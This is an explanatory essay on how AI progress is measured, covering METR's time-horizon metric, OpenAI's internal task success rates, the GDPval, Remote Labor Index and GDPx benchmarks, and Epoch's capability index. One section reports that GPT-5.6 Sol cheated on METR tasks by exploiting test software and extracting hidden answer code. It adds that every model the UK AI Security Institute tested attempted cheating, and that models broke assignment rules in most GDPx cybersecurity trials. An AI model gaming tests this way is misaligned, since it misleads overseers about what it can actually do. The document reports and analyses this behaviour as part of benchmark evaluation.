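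## The length of task a model can complete

Sumner conveyed the size of the Bun rewrite by estimating how long it would have taken people. METR, the nonprofit that ran the trials with developers, uses the same idea to measure AI progress. Its measure, the *time horizon*, is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, AI researchers and Wall Street investors study METR's chart of these horizons for signs that the boom is speeding up or ending.

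The measure appeals to people who want to compare models with humans because it is expressed in human working time. Few employers would know how to interpret a score of 80 percent on a programming test, but eight hours sounds like a working day. Whether those eight hours resemble a real working day depends on how METR calculates the figure.

### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR starts by timing how long people take to complete tasks. For most of 2026 it used Time Horizon 1.1, a collection of 228 tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to the blog emptysqua.re, one task is to speed up a Python program by moving its calculations to a graphics chip, which takes a specialist about eight hours.

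The people METR hires to do the tasks are skilled professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models, and METR asks them to finish as fast as they can. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the length of most tasks is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. For example, if three people finish a task in 2, 4 and 8 hours, its length is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, or 4 hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or the times of people who checked the task for faults.

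Each model then attempts every task six times, in a harness that lets it run programs and correct its own work. A program scores the results, and reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated.

Models usually succeed on short tasks and fail on long ones, with a wide band in between where they do some of each. METR summarises this pattern by fitting a *logistic curve*, an S-shaped curve that falls from 1 to 0 as tasks get longer. One way to write it is

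P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h/t)))

P is the probability that the model completes a task that takes a person t hours. The fit finds the values of h and β that best match the model's successes and failures. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and P is 1/2, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. The slope β determines how steeply P falls each time t doubles.

Suppose a model has a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours and a slope β of 0.6. For P to be 80 percent, β × log₂(h/t) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, or 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31, so the task must be 2.31 doublings shorter than 16 hours. Its length is therefore 16 / 2^2.31, or about 3.2 hours.

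| Time a person needs | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% |
| 3.2 hours | 80% |
| 8 hours | 65% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 32 hours | 35% |
| 64 hours | 23% |

A fivefold difference between the two horizons is typical of the models in METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), but the difference is larger for some models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes for that model and an 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes. The first is almost 11 times as long as the second. The 80 percent horizon was about the same as for older models.

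In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that 50 percent is a low bar and that reliability has been the main problem with these systems. On the curve in the example, the model would succeed 99 percent of the time on tasks of about five minutes. METR doesn't publish 99 percent horizons, because measuring them would take a great many very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could ruin the result. It expects them to follow a similar trend, since the 50 and 80 percent horizons have followed similar trends.

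A model that succeeds half the time can be good enough if someone can easily tell success from failure and run it again. Retrying helps less than it would if the attempts were independent. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed third, one attempt at each task will complete about half of them, and retries will raise that to at most about two-thirds.

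### Why sixteen hours is not two days at the office

The 16 hours are the time a person needs to complete the task. Models that complete a task usually do so several times faster than people, and the horizon doesn't measure how long a model can keep working unsupervised.

A 16-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model can do everything people do in 16 hours. METR expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Its own tasks come from only a few fields and are more clearly specified than most work. Getting two departments to agree on a budget might also take someone 16 hours, but no program can score the result, and the departments may change their minds halfway through.

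Even within programming, METR's task times are longer than an employee who knows the code would need. METR times people who have never seen the project, so it compares them to new hires or freelancers. An employee who wrote the code may already know where the fault is and fix it in a fraction of the time.

A large amount of work isn't always a long task. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. By that standard, the Bun rewrite is poor evidence of a horizon of a year or more, because the 64 copies of Claude could translate different files at the same time, though the later debugging was harder to divide.

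METR gave similar warnings when it introduced the measure. Models then had horizons of about an hour, but *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) noted that they couldn't reliably do even fairly low-skill computer work, such as that of a remote executive assistant. Longer horizons are even harder to interpret. METR (2026) points out that most tasks that take people months require collaboration, but none of its own tasks involve a conversation with a human. A three-year horizon therefore wouldn't show whether a model could replace someone who gets a manager's usual feedback on a three-year project.

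### The rise from minutes to hours

The 50 percent horizon grew from a few minutes to at least 16 hours in about three years.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | released February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | released August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
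| Claude Opus 4.5 | released November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 3 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | released February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours | – |

The first four rows are from January 2026. In March, METR corrected a fitting mistake that had made some recent values up to 20 percent too high. An error of that size makes little difference to a rise of more than 200-fold.

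The speed of the rise is less certain. METR originally found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In its Time Horizon 1.1 update, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. It reports that these changes raised GPT-5's horizon by 55 percent and lowered those of two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent, although the models themselves had not changed. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, so part of the apparent speed depends on which tasks METR includes.

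Long tasks were the scarcest, with only 31 of the 228 taking eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just 5 of those, and the lengths of the other 26 were estimates. When a model solves most of the long tasks, METR has little evidence of where its ability ends, which is why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 reaches 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's David Rein, who wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real.

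METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the collection as nearly saturated. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

A more basic objection is that the method almost guarantees a steady doubling. *How to game the METR plot* argues that because METR assumes a logistic curve, a new model needs to solve only a few more tasks to continue the trend. Suppose a collection has ten tasks at each of the lengths 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 hours and so on. Each doubling of the horizon then requires about ten more solved tasks. If a model family gains ten tasks every four months, its horizon doubles about every four months, even though the number of solved tasks rises linearly.

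This objection is right about the shape of the curve, but it doesn't explain away the progress. The logistic assumption can't make a model solve another task, and horizons would have stopped growing if models had stopped improving. The additional tasks that models now solve also take people longer than the earlier ones did. The objection does undermine any special meaning in the exponential shape, especially since developers are training models on the same kinds of task.

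### Cheating, and the people METR timed

METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much can depend on a single scoring decision. In some runs, the model exploited the test software to learn about hidden tests or extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy* gives the three horizons that METR calculated:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon |
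|---|---|
| Count them as failures | about 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | about 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours |

METR didn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure makes the horizon too short if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Excluding the runs with cheating probably makes it too long, because models may cheat more often on tasks they can't otherwise solve. The only clean solution is to test a model that doesn't or can't cheat, which may be hard to arrange. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in July that every model it had tested for cheating had attempted it.

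Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are contrived and that its timings come from a very small, biased sample of its staff's peers. He thinks people can learn almost nothing from the chart about whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

METR agrees with much of the first complaint. Its original paper lists ways its tasks differ from real ones, several of which Witkin quotes: a program can score every task, none involve working with or against other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few punish a single mistake severely. In the same paper, METR also found that models did much worse on "messier" tasks. In later research, it found that models succeeded substantially less often when people judged the whole result than when it was scored automatically. This fits with the maintainers rejecting about half of the patches that had passed their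 tests.

A biased sample of people can distort the comparison with humans without changing the trend. If METR had hired people who were half as fast on every task, every horizon would be twice as long but the doubling time would be the same. The trend would be wrong if the bias grew with the length of the task. For instance, unfamiliarity with a project might delay a freelancer by a few minutes on a short repair and several days on a long one. With only five long tasks timed, METR had little evidence to rule this out.

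Witkin's conclusion still goes too far. METR found that the time experts take strongly predicts whether a model will succeed, so a task's length reflects how hard it is for models as well as people. Newer models also complete tasks of this kind that older ones couldn't. But a program can check the results of all these tasks, and developers can use such tasks for reinforcement learning. The time horizon therefore measures progress on the kind of task where that training works best.

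### METR's tests of judgment

METR's next version addressed the shortage of long tasks and untidy ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published it on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), drawing on coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added open-ended tasks and tasks with much longer estimated times than those in the original collection. METR found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

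Longer tasks make it possible to measure longer time horizons, but timing people on them is expensive. Someone who attempts a 200-hour task has to be paid for five working weeks, and METR would want several people to attempt each one. As horizons grow, METR will probably have to estimate the lengths of more tasks.

The update also tests work that relies on judgment, which matters for automating AI research. Models already contribute to that research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated in a separate study that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. But a researcher also has to choose which question to pursue and recognise a bad experiment. It can take months to find out whether such a judgment was right, so developers can't easily reward it in training.

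In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. This is a good test of judgment because an evaluation can run perfectly and still be worthless, for example if its tasks have an easy shortcut or measure something nobody needs to know.

Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level that METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both statements can be true if the bar marks a passable design and METR wants more than that from an evaluation it would use. Newsroom America doesn't define the bar, so the question of usefulness remains open. Both statements suggest that the designs are well short of an expert's best work, and the second also suggests that models are improving.

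In another test, METR had models score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. No program can check whether a philosophical argument is good, so any grading of the models must depend at some point on human opinion, and a model could lose points for disagreeing with people who were wrong. But a researcher who can't tell a strong argument from a weak one will also have trouble deciding what an experiment has shown, and the result is at least a warning that models may have this trouble.

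Nobody can yet compare how fast models are improving at judgment with how fast they are improving at programming. Progress from "clearly below" to "borderline above" a bar has no unit, so it can't be measured in doublings. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, often a critic of claims about AI, welcomed the more open-ended tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them.

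### Success rates at OpenAI

AI companies can avoid some of these problems by recording what happens when their own employees give work to agents. On 18 November, two days before METR's update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gave estimates of how often agents completed research tasks without help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
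| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These are large improvements in seven months, but the results are still far below what we would expect from METR's measurements. A model with a horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 0.6 should complete about 81 percent of three-hour tasks, yet OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of the tasks around that length.

Success also varied with the type of work. Agents succeeded on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35 percent of those that involved launching one, and only 25 percent of those that required code to run finished models for users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also gives figures for communication (69 percent), analysis (58 percent) and building research infrastructure (43 percent). Some of this variation may come from length, if monitoring tasks tend to be short.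 But it is still a reason to be cautious about describing what a model can do with a single number of hours.

The rate for inference code is low even though models train on programming more than anything else. Code that serves millions of users has to be fast and work with a large existing system, as well as pass tests. TechRadar also reports that agents struggle with software quality, research judgment and planning experiments, and that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

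An agent that can't finish a task alone may still save time. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30 percent of their team's computing power. The median answer to a separate question was 40 percent of the team's staff. METR's first trial with developers showed that such answers don't measure productivity, but they suggest that measuring only what agents finish unaided leaves out much of what researchers value in them.

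### Nine minutes and sixteen minutes

The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's chart badly misleads people about real work. He calculates that models succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for tasks that may have been ambiguous or impossible and for agents' tools that may have failed.

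Naam compares these figures with 80 percent horizons on METR's tasks. METR hadn't measured the newest models, so he estimated their horizons from a general index of benchmark scores. His estimates are about 9 hours for OpenAI, which is 33 times the internal figure there, and about 6 hours for Google, which is 41 times the internal figure.

These estimates are a weak part of his argument, because they extrapolate the relationship between the index and the horizon beyond the models METR had measured on both. But the gap doesn't depend entirely on them. Naam puts the measured 80 percent horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 4 hours, which is still 15 times as long as 16 minutes.

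A better reply is that METR times people who are new to a project, while the internal figures concern work that employees know well. Naam himself mentions an estimate that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster than the people METR times. At that ratio, a job that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes might take METR's contractor 160 minutes, and the gap at OpenAI would shrink from a factor of 33 to 3.3. If insiders are only three times faster, the gap is still a factor of 11.

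The correction makes METR's and OpenAI's figures more consistent, but it doesn't make the agents any more useful to OpenAI. An employer deciding whether to delegate a job cares how long its own staff would need. Employees are also good at their jobs partly because they know the project, and models will have to acquire that knowledge, or be given it, to replace them.

Untidy tasks probably account for much of the rest. An 80 percent horizon is especially sensitive to failures unrelated to length, such as those caused by unclear instructions. Suppose a tenth of all tasks, whatever their length, became impossible for the model with a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 0.6. Its 50 percent horizon would fall to about 12 hours, but its 80 percent horizon would fall from 3.2 hours to about 1.5. Naam's adjustment to OpenAI's data is meant to remove such failures, and he finds that uncertainty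 about the adjustment doesn't change his overall conclusions much.

### Whether the gap is closing

More importantly, Naam claims that the gap is widening. He says OpenAI's internal 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. Insiders' greater speed can't explain this, because if they are always ten times faster than METR's contractors, the gap is always ten times too large but doesn't grow.

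OpenAI's percentages allow a rough check over a slightly longer period. Take 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths of tasks in its two groups, and draw a logistic curve through the two success rates for each month:

| Horizon implied by OpenAI's figures | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
| 80% success | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

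A horizon that doubles every four months grows 3.4 times in seven months. So the internal 50 percent horizon grew somewhat more slowly than METR's trend, and the 80 percent horizon hardly grew at all. Naam appears to be right about the gap at 80 percent, but the choice of success rate makes a large difference. At 50 percent, the same data show models improving quickly at real work.

The 80 percent figures are less secure, because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than those in either group. Two success rates are also just enough to determine a curve, so no data are left to test whether it fits. Still, the difference between the rows has a plausible cause. The agents' odds of success rose more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, which would make sense if many of the remaining failures on short tasks come from missing context or unclear requests rather than from the amount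 of work.

The tasks may also have changed, because employees tend to give agents harder work as the agents improve. Suppose researchers delegate ten easy three-hour tasks in March, and the agents complete five. By October the agents can complete nine of ten such tasks, so the researchers also delegate ten harder three-hour tasks, and the agents complete three of those. The overall success rate has risen only from 50 to 60 percent, although on the easy tasks it has risen to 90. Selection can also raise the success rate, because employees who learn what agents are good at may give them only that work.

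Much depends on which effect is larger. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. At one doubling every four months, OpenAI's agents would need about 20 months before they could complete real work tasks as long as the METR tasks that Naam's estimate implies they can complete today. At the pace in the bottom row of the table, they would need almost eight years.

OpenAI could find out more by saving a sample of the tasks its employees delegated in March, with the code and documents as they were then, and giving the same tasks to each new model. People would have to judge many of the results, and OpenAI would have to keep the sample out of training data. But since the tasks would be the same, any rise in the success rate would come from the models and their harness.

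## Paid professional work

Most people who work at a computer are neither programmers nor AI researchers. Three recent tests cover a wider range of paid work, and the best scores on them are about 80, 41 and 12 percent. Someone who knew only one of these scores could conclude that models have overtaken professionals, or that they have barely started to catch up. The tests differ in how much information the model gets, how much it has to deliver and what counts as success.

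### GDPval and the expert's version

OpenAI introduced the GDPval benchmark in September 2025. It is named after gross domestic product, the starting point for choosing its tasks (OpenAI, *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks*, 2025). *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy, with tasks based on the work of professionals who average 14 years' experience. According to Epoch AI, the occupations are the best-paid in each sector among those done mostly on computers. The benchmark has 1,320 tasks, 220 of them public, and an expert needs about seven hours on average to complete one.

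The model has to produce something a manager or client would receive, such as a spreadsheet, report or presentation. A human professional produces a version too. Another expert in the field then compares the two unlabeled versions and picks the better one or calls it a tie.

At launch, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6 percent of these comparisons. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) reports that GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9 percent by December 2025. The highest score for the public tasks on Mercor's *GDPval* leaderboard is now 79.9 percent. Counting ties as successes raises the models' scores a little. Two equally good workers who tied a tenth of the time would each score 55 percent.

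Disagreement among the graders, by contrast, lowers a strong model's score. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports that human experts gave the same verdict only 71 percent of the time. Suppose there are no ties, one version is always better, and each grader independently picks it with the same probability. For two graders to agree 71 percent of the time, that probability must be about 82 percent. A model whose work was better every time would then score only about 82 percent, so a score of 80 could be close to the maximum. Experts may also disagree because they want different things from a report, in which case neither version is simply better.

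Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* avoids this ceiling by comparing models' work with one another and converting the results into Elo ratings, as used in chess. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866. These ratings can keep rising after models surpass the experts, but they can't show when that happens because the scale is anchored to a model instead of a person.

GDPval is limited as a test of professional work mainly because its prompts supply all the details the model needs. In most jobs, someone has to collect those details first, and may not know which ones exist.

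### Freelance projects from start to finish

A month after GDPval, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that warns about the risks of AI, and the data company Scale AI released a test on which AI systems scored much lower. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) aims to measure how much remote work AI can automate by giving AI systems whole projects that freelancers had been paid to complete.

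Welingelichte Kringen's *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af*, a Dutch news report, describes the 240 projects, which came from the freelance website Upwork and had taken people an average of 29 hours. They were worth more than $140,000 in total, but half cost $200 or less. A model gets the client's brief and files, a budget, and up to 24 hours. Professionals then judge whether the result is as good as the freelancer's and so acceptable to a client.

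The best system completed 2.5 percent of the projects to this standard in October 2025, and the record had risen to 15.8 percent by July 2026. In the 10 November ranking, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent, about twice the scores of the next two systems, Claude Opus 5.5 (21.3 percent) and GPT-6 Astra (20.8 percent).

Models do best at sound effects, logos, advertisements, reports, and finding and organising data. They have the most trouble with projects whose files have to fit together, such as a 3D model of a house that must look right from every side. Programming projects also often go wrong, despite models' high scores on programming tests. One difference is that a paid project has to deliver a whole product, while a SWE-bench task requires a single fix to one that already works.

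The test compares a model's work with that of the freelancer who completed the project, not with an average freelancer's. A second freelancer given the same brief might not have matched that work either. In METR's study, software maintainers accepted only 68 percent of human patches that projects had already merged. If professionals would accept a second freelancer's work 70 percent of the time, a model that scored 41.3 percent would reach 59 percent of the human rate.

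### Two thousand files

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the AI and chip industries, published *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) on 2 November 2026. *GDPx* argues that AI companies will earn their first trillion dollars in a few fields where very capable models are most valuable. It therefore covers 11 fields, including finance, law, biology and chip design, and deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance.

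The models work in simulated workplaces with a default time limit of eight hours. Under30CEO describes one finance assignment, in which a fund is buying about 62 percent of a snack company for $880 million. The model has to find the relevant facts in about 2,000 files. Menow's *Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT* explains that some fields are graded pass or fail and others on a continuous scale. The overall score averages three attempts and gives every field equal weight.

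On SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* leaderboard, Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 12.0 percent, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9 and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6. The test has only 206 tasks, so these small differences may be due to chance. Kan and colleagues report that in finance and law "basically every model scores exactly 0". Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a Turkish account of the results, adds that only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance and that no model did in law.

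There are several reasons not to read 12 percent as the share of professional work that models can do. One is that Kan and colleagues were looking for tasks that the best models would fail. They describe the expertise needed to create finance or cybersecurity tasks that models solve less than 20 percent of the time and that are hard "for the right reasons". The benchmark was therefore designed to produce low scores, as the ARC tests were.

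Safety filters, which stop a model from answering requests that look dangerous, also lowered some scores. Kan and colleagues say the filters held back Opus 5.5 and Astra in cybersecurity, biology and alignment (the field that studies how to make AI systems behave as intended). According to Tamindir, Astra comes first when those three fields are excluded. A blocked request is a real failure for the customer, but it is weak evidence about whether the model could have done the work.

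The people who made the tasks also had something to gain from low scores. Tamindir reports that they came from 14 start-ups that sell training data to AI companies, and a zero in law can help such a start-up sell legal training data. According to Under30CEO, SemiAnalysis says it accepted only partners whose work passed its quality checks on the first try. But OpenAI also had a quality process for SWE-bench Verified and later found serious faults in the benchmark. When every model scores zero, the tasks may be very hard or they may be unfair. Testing human professionals under the same eight-hour limit could help to show which. OpenAI had the opposite incentive with GDPval, because it sells the models that the test compares with experts.

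### The snack company in three versions

The snack company purchase shows how much a test's design changes the work. The GDPx version below is the real assignment, and the other two are invented to fit the designs of GDPval and the Remote Labor Index.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | GDPx |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model gets | The company's accounts, the expected growth in sales and a request for a valuation | A client's brief and a folder of project files | A simulated workplace with about 2,000 files |
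| What it has to do | Make one spreadsheet | Deliver a spreadsheet, a written report and charts that all agree | Find the facts that matter and base the analysis on them |
| How it succeeds | An expert likes the spreadsheet at least as much as a professional's | Professionals judge the whole project as good as the freelancer's | The result meets the criteria for the task |

In the first version, someone has already decided which accounts are right and how fast sales will grow, so the model mostly has to calculate and present the results. In the second, the model has to keep several documents consistent, so if it corrects the sales figure in the spreadsheet, it also has to correct the report and redraw the charts. In the third, the files might include two versions of the accounts and an email explaining that one is wrong. A model that misses the email can recommend the wrong price even if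 its calculations are correct.

*DeepFinance* (Hahn et al., 2026) tested 22 model configurations on 21 finance tasks that take a professional an average of 27.1 hours. The best models often calculated correctly from the wrong inputs, or found evidence that should have changed a decision but didn't act on it. An employee who made these mistakes would probably score well on a finance exam but still need close supervision.

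Yet GPT-6 Astra met 57.6 percent of the criteria in DeepFinance, compared with zero in the finance part of GDPx. The DeepFinance tasks come with only 19 files on average, which makes the search much easier. The scoring also differs. Each DeepFinance task has about 84 criteria, and a model gets credit for each one it meets. If passing a task required meeting all 84, even a model with a 99 percent chance on each criterion, independently of the others, would pass only 43 percent of the tasks. An exact zero for nearly every model in GDPx would be unsurprising under such all-or-nothing grading.

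Models don't always score this low when they have to look for information. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on the regular work of Epoch AI's staff, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Models had to gather context and use tools, and the two best met about two-thirds of the criteria. The table collects Astra's results.

| Test | What the score counts | GPT-6 Astra |
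|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's own work | Share of criteria met | 65% |
| DeepFinance | Share of criteria met | 57.6% |
| Remote Labor Index | Share of projects a client would accept | 20.8% |
| GDPx, all fields | Average result over three attempts | 9.6% |
| GDPx, finance | Average result over three attempts | 0% |

### Better than the expert's, and still not good enough

A model can win most of its comparisons with experts even if clients would reject most of its projects. The win rate compares the model's work with a single attempt by one person, whereas the acceptance rate depends on whether the work has a flaw that would stop a client from using it. The model's report could win because it is clearer and more thorough, even though it contains a wrong number. If both reports contain mistakes that would make a client send them back, the comparison still produces a winner or a tie.

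The size of a job also affects how often models complete it. If a client accepts a project only when all five of its parts are good enough, the chances multiply as they did for the five-digit sums. A model that succeeds on 48 percent of the parts will then complete about 2.5 percent of the projects, and one that succeeds on 84 percent will complete about 42 percent. Those results are close to the first and latest records on the Remote Labor Index, 2.5 and 41.3 percent. Real projects vary too much for this to be an estimate of the models' actual reliability, but the rise in the record may reflect a much more moderate improvement on the parts.

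Employers need both rates. A manager who checks every draft anyway can benefit from a model that usually writes a better first draft than the staff do. Patwardhan and colleagues describe this use when they discuss models doing GDPval tasks more cheaply and quickly with human oversight. A client who wants to hand over a project and get back something usable cares about the acceptance rate. That rate is the better guide to whether models can replace professionals rather than assist them, but it leaves out some requirements. A client might refuse to hire a contractor who broke the assignment's rules, however good the finished work was, and Tamindir reports that models in GDPx broke at least one rule in 196 of 200 cybersecurity trials.

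### How fast the scores have risen

| Test | First record | Later records |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 47.6% (September 2025) | 70.9% (December 2025); 79.9% on the public tasks |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (October 2025) | 15.8% (July 2026); 41.3% (November 2026) |
| GDPx | 12.0% (November 2026) | – |

Scores on GDPval rose by 23 points in less than three months. Patwardhan and colleagues had described progress up to the benchmark's launch as roughly linear. Gains have to shrink as scores approach the limit set by disagreements among graders, so the later gain of nine points may not mean that models are improving more slowly.

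The Remote Labor Index started much lower and rose by a factor of 16.5 in about a year. The Center for AI Safety says the score doubles every three months, which fits the first and last records. The doubling can't continue past early March 2027, when the score would reach 100 percent. The pace depends heavily on Claude Fable 5.2. Without it, the record would have gone from 15.8 percent in July to 21.3 percent in November, and at that pace a doubling would take about nine months. A single model is enough to prove that AI can do the projects, but a trend based on one jump may not last.

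The score of 2.5 percent in October 2025 was reasonable evidence that AI was nowhere near replacing freelancers, but poor evidence that it would stay that way. When a low score hardly moves despite heavy spending on better models, it suggests that the models lack something that more of the same training may not supply. If the score instead doubles every few months, that suggests the models lack reliability or practice, which developers know how to improve.

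GDPx has only one set of results, so nobody can tell yet which kind of low score it has. Those results appeared a week before Anthropic released Fable 5.2, and SemiAnalysis plans to update the test every three to six months. A quick rise could come from training on similar tasks, because the start-ups that wrote the test's tasks could sell developers similar simulated workplaces for reinforcement learning. Better evidence would be a rise in scores on legal or financial work prepared by people who sell no training data, such as old cases from a law firm's archive.

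The Center for AI Safety draws a stronger conclusion from the Remote Labor Index, that AI may soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people. But the test leaves out conversations with clients and projects that last for months. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, compared it with GDPval and a third benchmark and expected AI to become more useful in practice as scores on all three rise. But they found the tasks too well defined and self-contained for high scores to mean that AI could do a whole profession unaided. A freelance designer, for example, also has to find clients, work out what they want and handle changes to the brief partway through a project.

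Employment figures don't yet show how much of this work AI has taken over. Welingelichte Kringen reports that the number of young self-employed people in creative and language occupations in the Netherlands fell from 13,000 to 11,000. An early effect of AI would appear in this sort of work, but the Dutch government had also become stricter about companies that hire employees as supposed freelancers. That was the main reason self-employment fell overall. The national statistics office doesn't say whether AI contributed.

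## A single capability index and the forecasts drawn from it

The best scores on the three tests of paid work range from 12 to 80 percent, which makes it hard to tell how good models are overall. Epoch AI tries to measure this with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. The best models' index scores keep rising, and some forecasters use the trend to predict when models will overtake people. Such a forecast makes sense only if a single ability explains most of the benchmark scores.

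### How the index works

An ordinary average wouldn't work, because few models have taken all the same tests. Old models never took the newest ones, and nobody learns much by running new models on tests they would ace. Epoch instead uses a method that exam boards use to compare pupils who sat different papers. It gives each model an ability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D. In the simplest form of the method, a model's expected score is

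score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(C − D)))

A model scores 50 percent if its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty, 73 percent if its ability is one unit higher, and 27 percent if it is one unit lower. Epoch's full formula also gives each benchmark a slope, because scores rise faster with ability on some tests than on others. Nobody knows the abilities or difficulties beforehand, so a program looks for the values that best match all the scores at once.

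Suppose two models take two benchmarks:

| | Benchmark X | Benchmark Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 12% |
| Model B | 73% | 27% |

Only the differences between abilities and difficulties matter, so we can set A's ability at 0. A scored 50 percent on X, so X's difficulty is also 0. B scored 73 percent on X, so B's ability is 1, and B scored 27 percent on Y, so Y's difficulty is 2. We can check these numbers against A's score on Y. An ability of 0 and a difficulty of 2 should produce a score of 12 percent, which is what A got. If A had scored 30 percent on Y, no set of numbers would fit all four scores exactly, and the program would have to use the closest fit.

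Model B beats model A by 23 points on test X and 15 points on test Y, but both gaps reflect the same difference in ability. If a third model takes only Y and scores 73 percent, its ability must be 3, so it would probably score 95 percent on X. The index can therefore compare models that never took the same test, as long as other models connect the tests. It can also keep rising after an old benchmark is saturated.

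The units are arbitrary. Epoch chose them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and no point on the scale marks the human level.

The formula also assumes that models differ in only one ability. Suppose one model scores 73 percent in mathematics and 27 percent in writing, and another does the reverse. The program will assign both models the same ability and predict that each scores 50 percent on both tests, so every prediction will be wrong by 23 points. If real models often differed like this, the index would leave out most of what an employer needs to know.

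### What a common factor may be

Researchers can use *factor analysis* to check how much a single number leaves out. It looks for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that could produce the correlations among many test scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) reviews earlier attempts to apply this and a similar method to language models.

Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models in 2023 and found three factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The average correlation between pairs of tests was 0.56, where 1 is a perfect match. The three factors fitted the scores poorly by the usual standards, which is unsurprising with so few models.

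Ilić and Gignac (2024) analysed 591 models. They expected to find separate abilities like those psychologists describe in people, such as reasoning and reading, but could not make that structure fit the data. They found one factor that influenced scores on every test and accounted for about 66 percent of their variation, along with a narrower factor for reading, writing and specialised knowledge. In a third analysis, of 77 models and seven benchmarks, Ruan and colleagues summarised about 80 percent of the variation with one number per model and 97 percent with three.

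These results support the use of a single index, because one number captures most of the differences among models. But Kearns argues that the dominant factor may largely be a proxy for model size.

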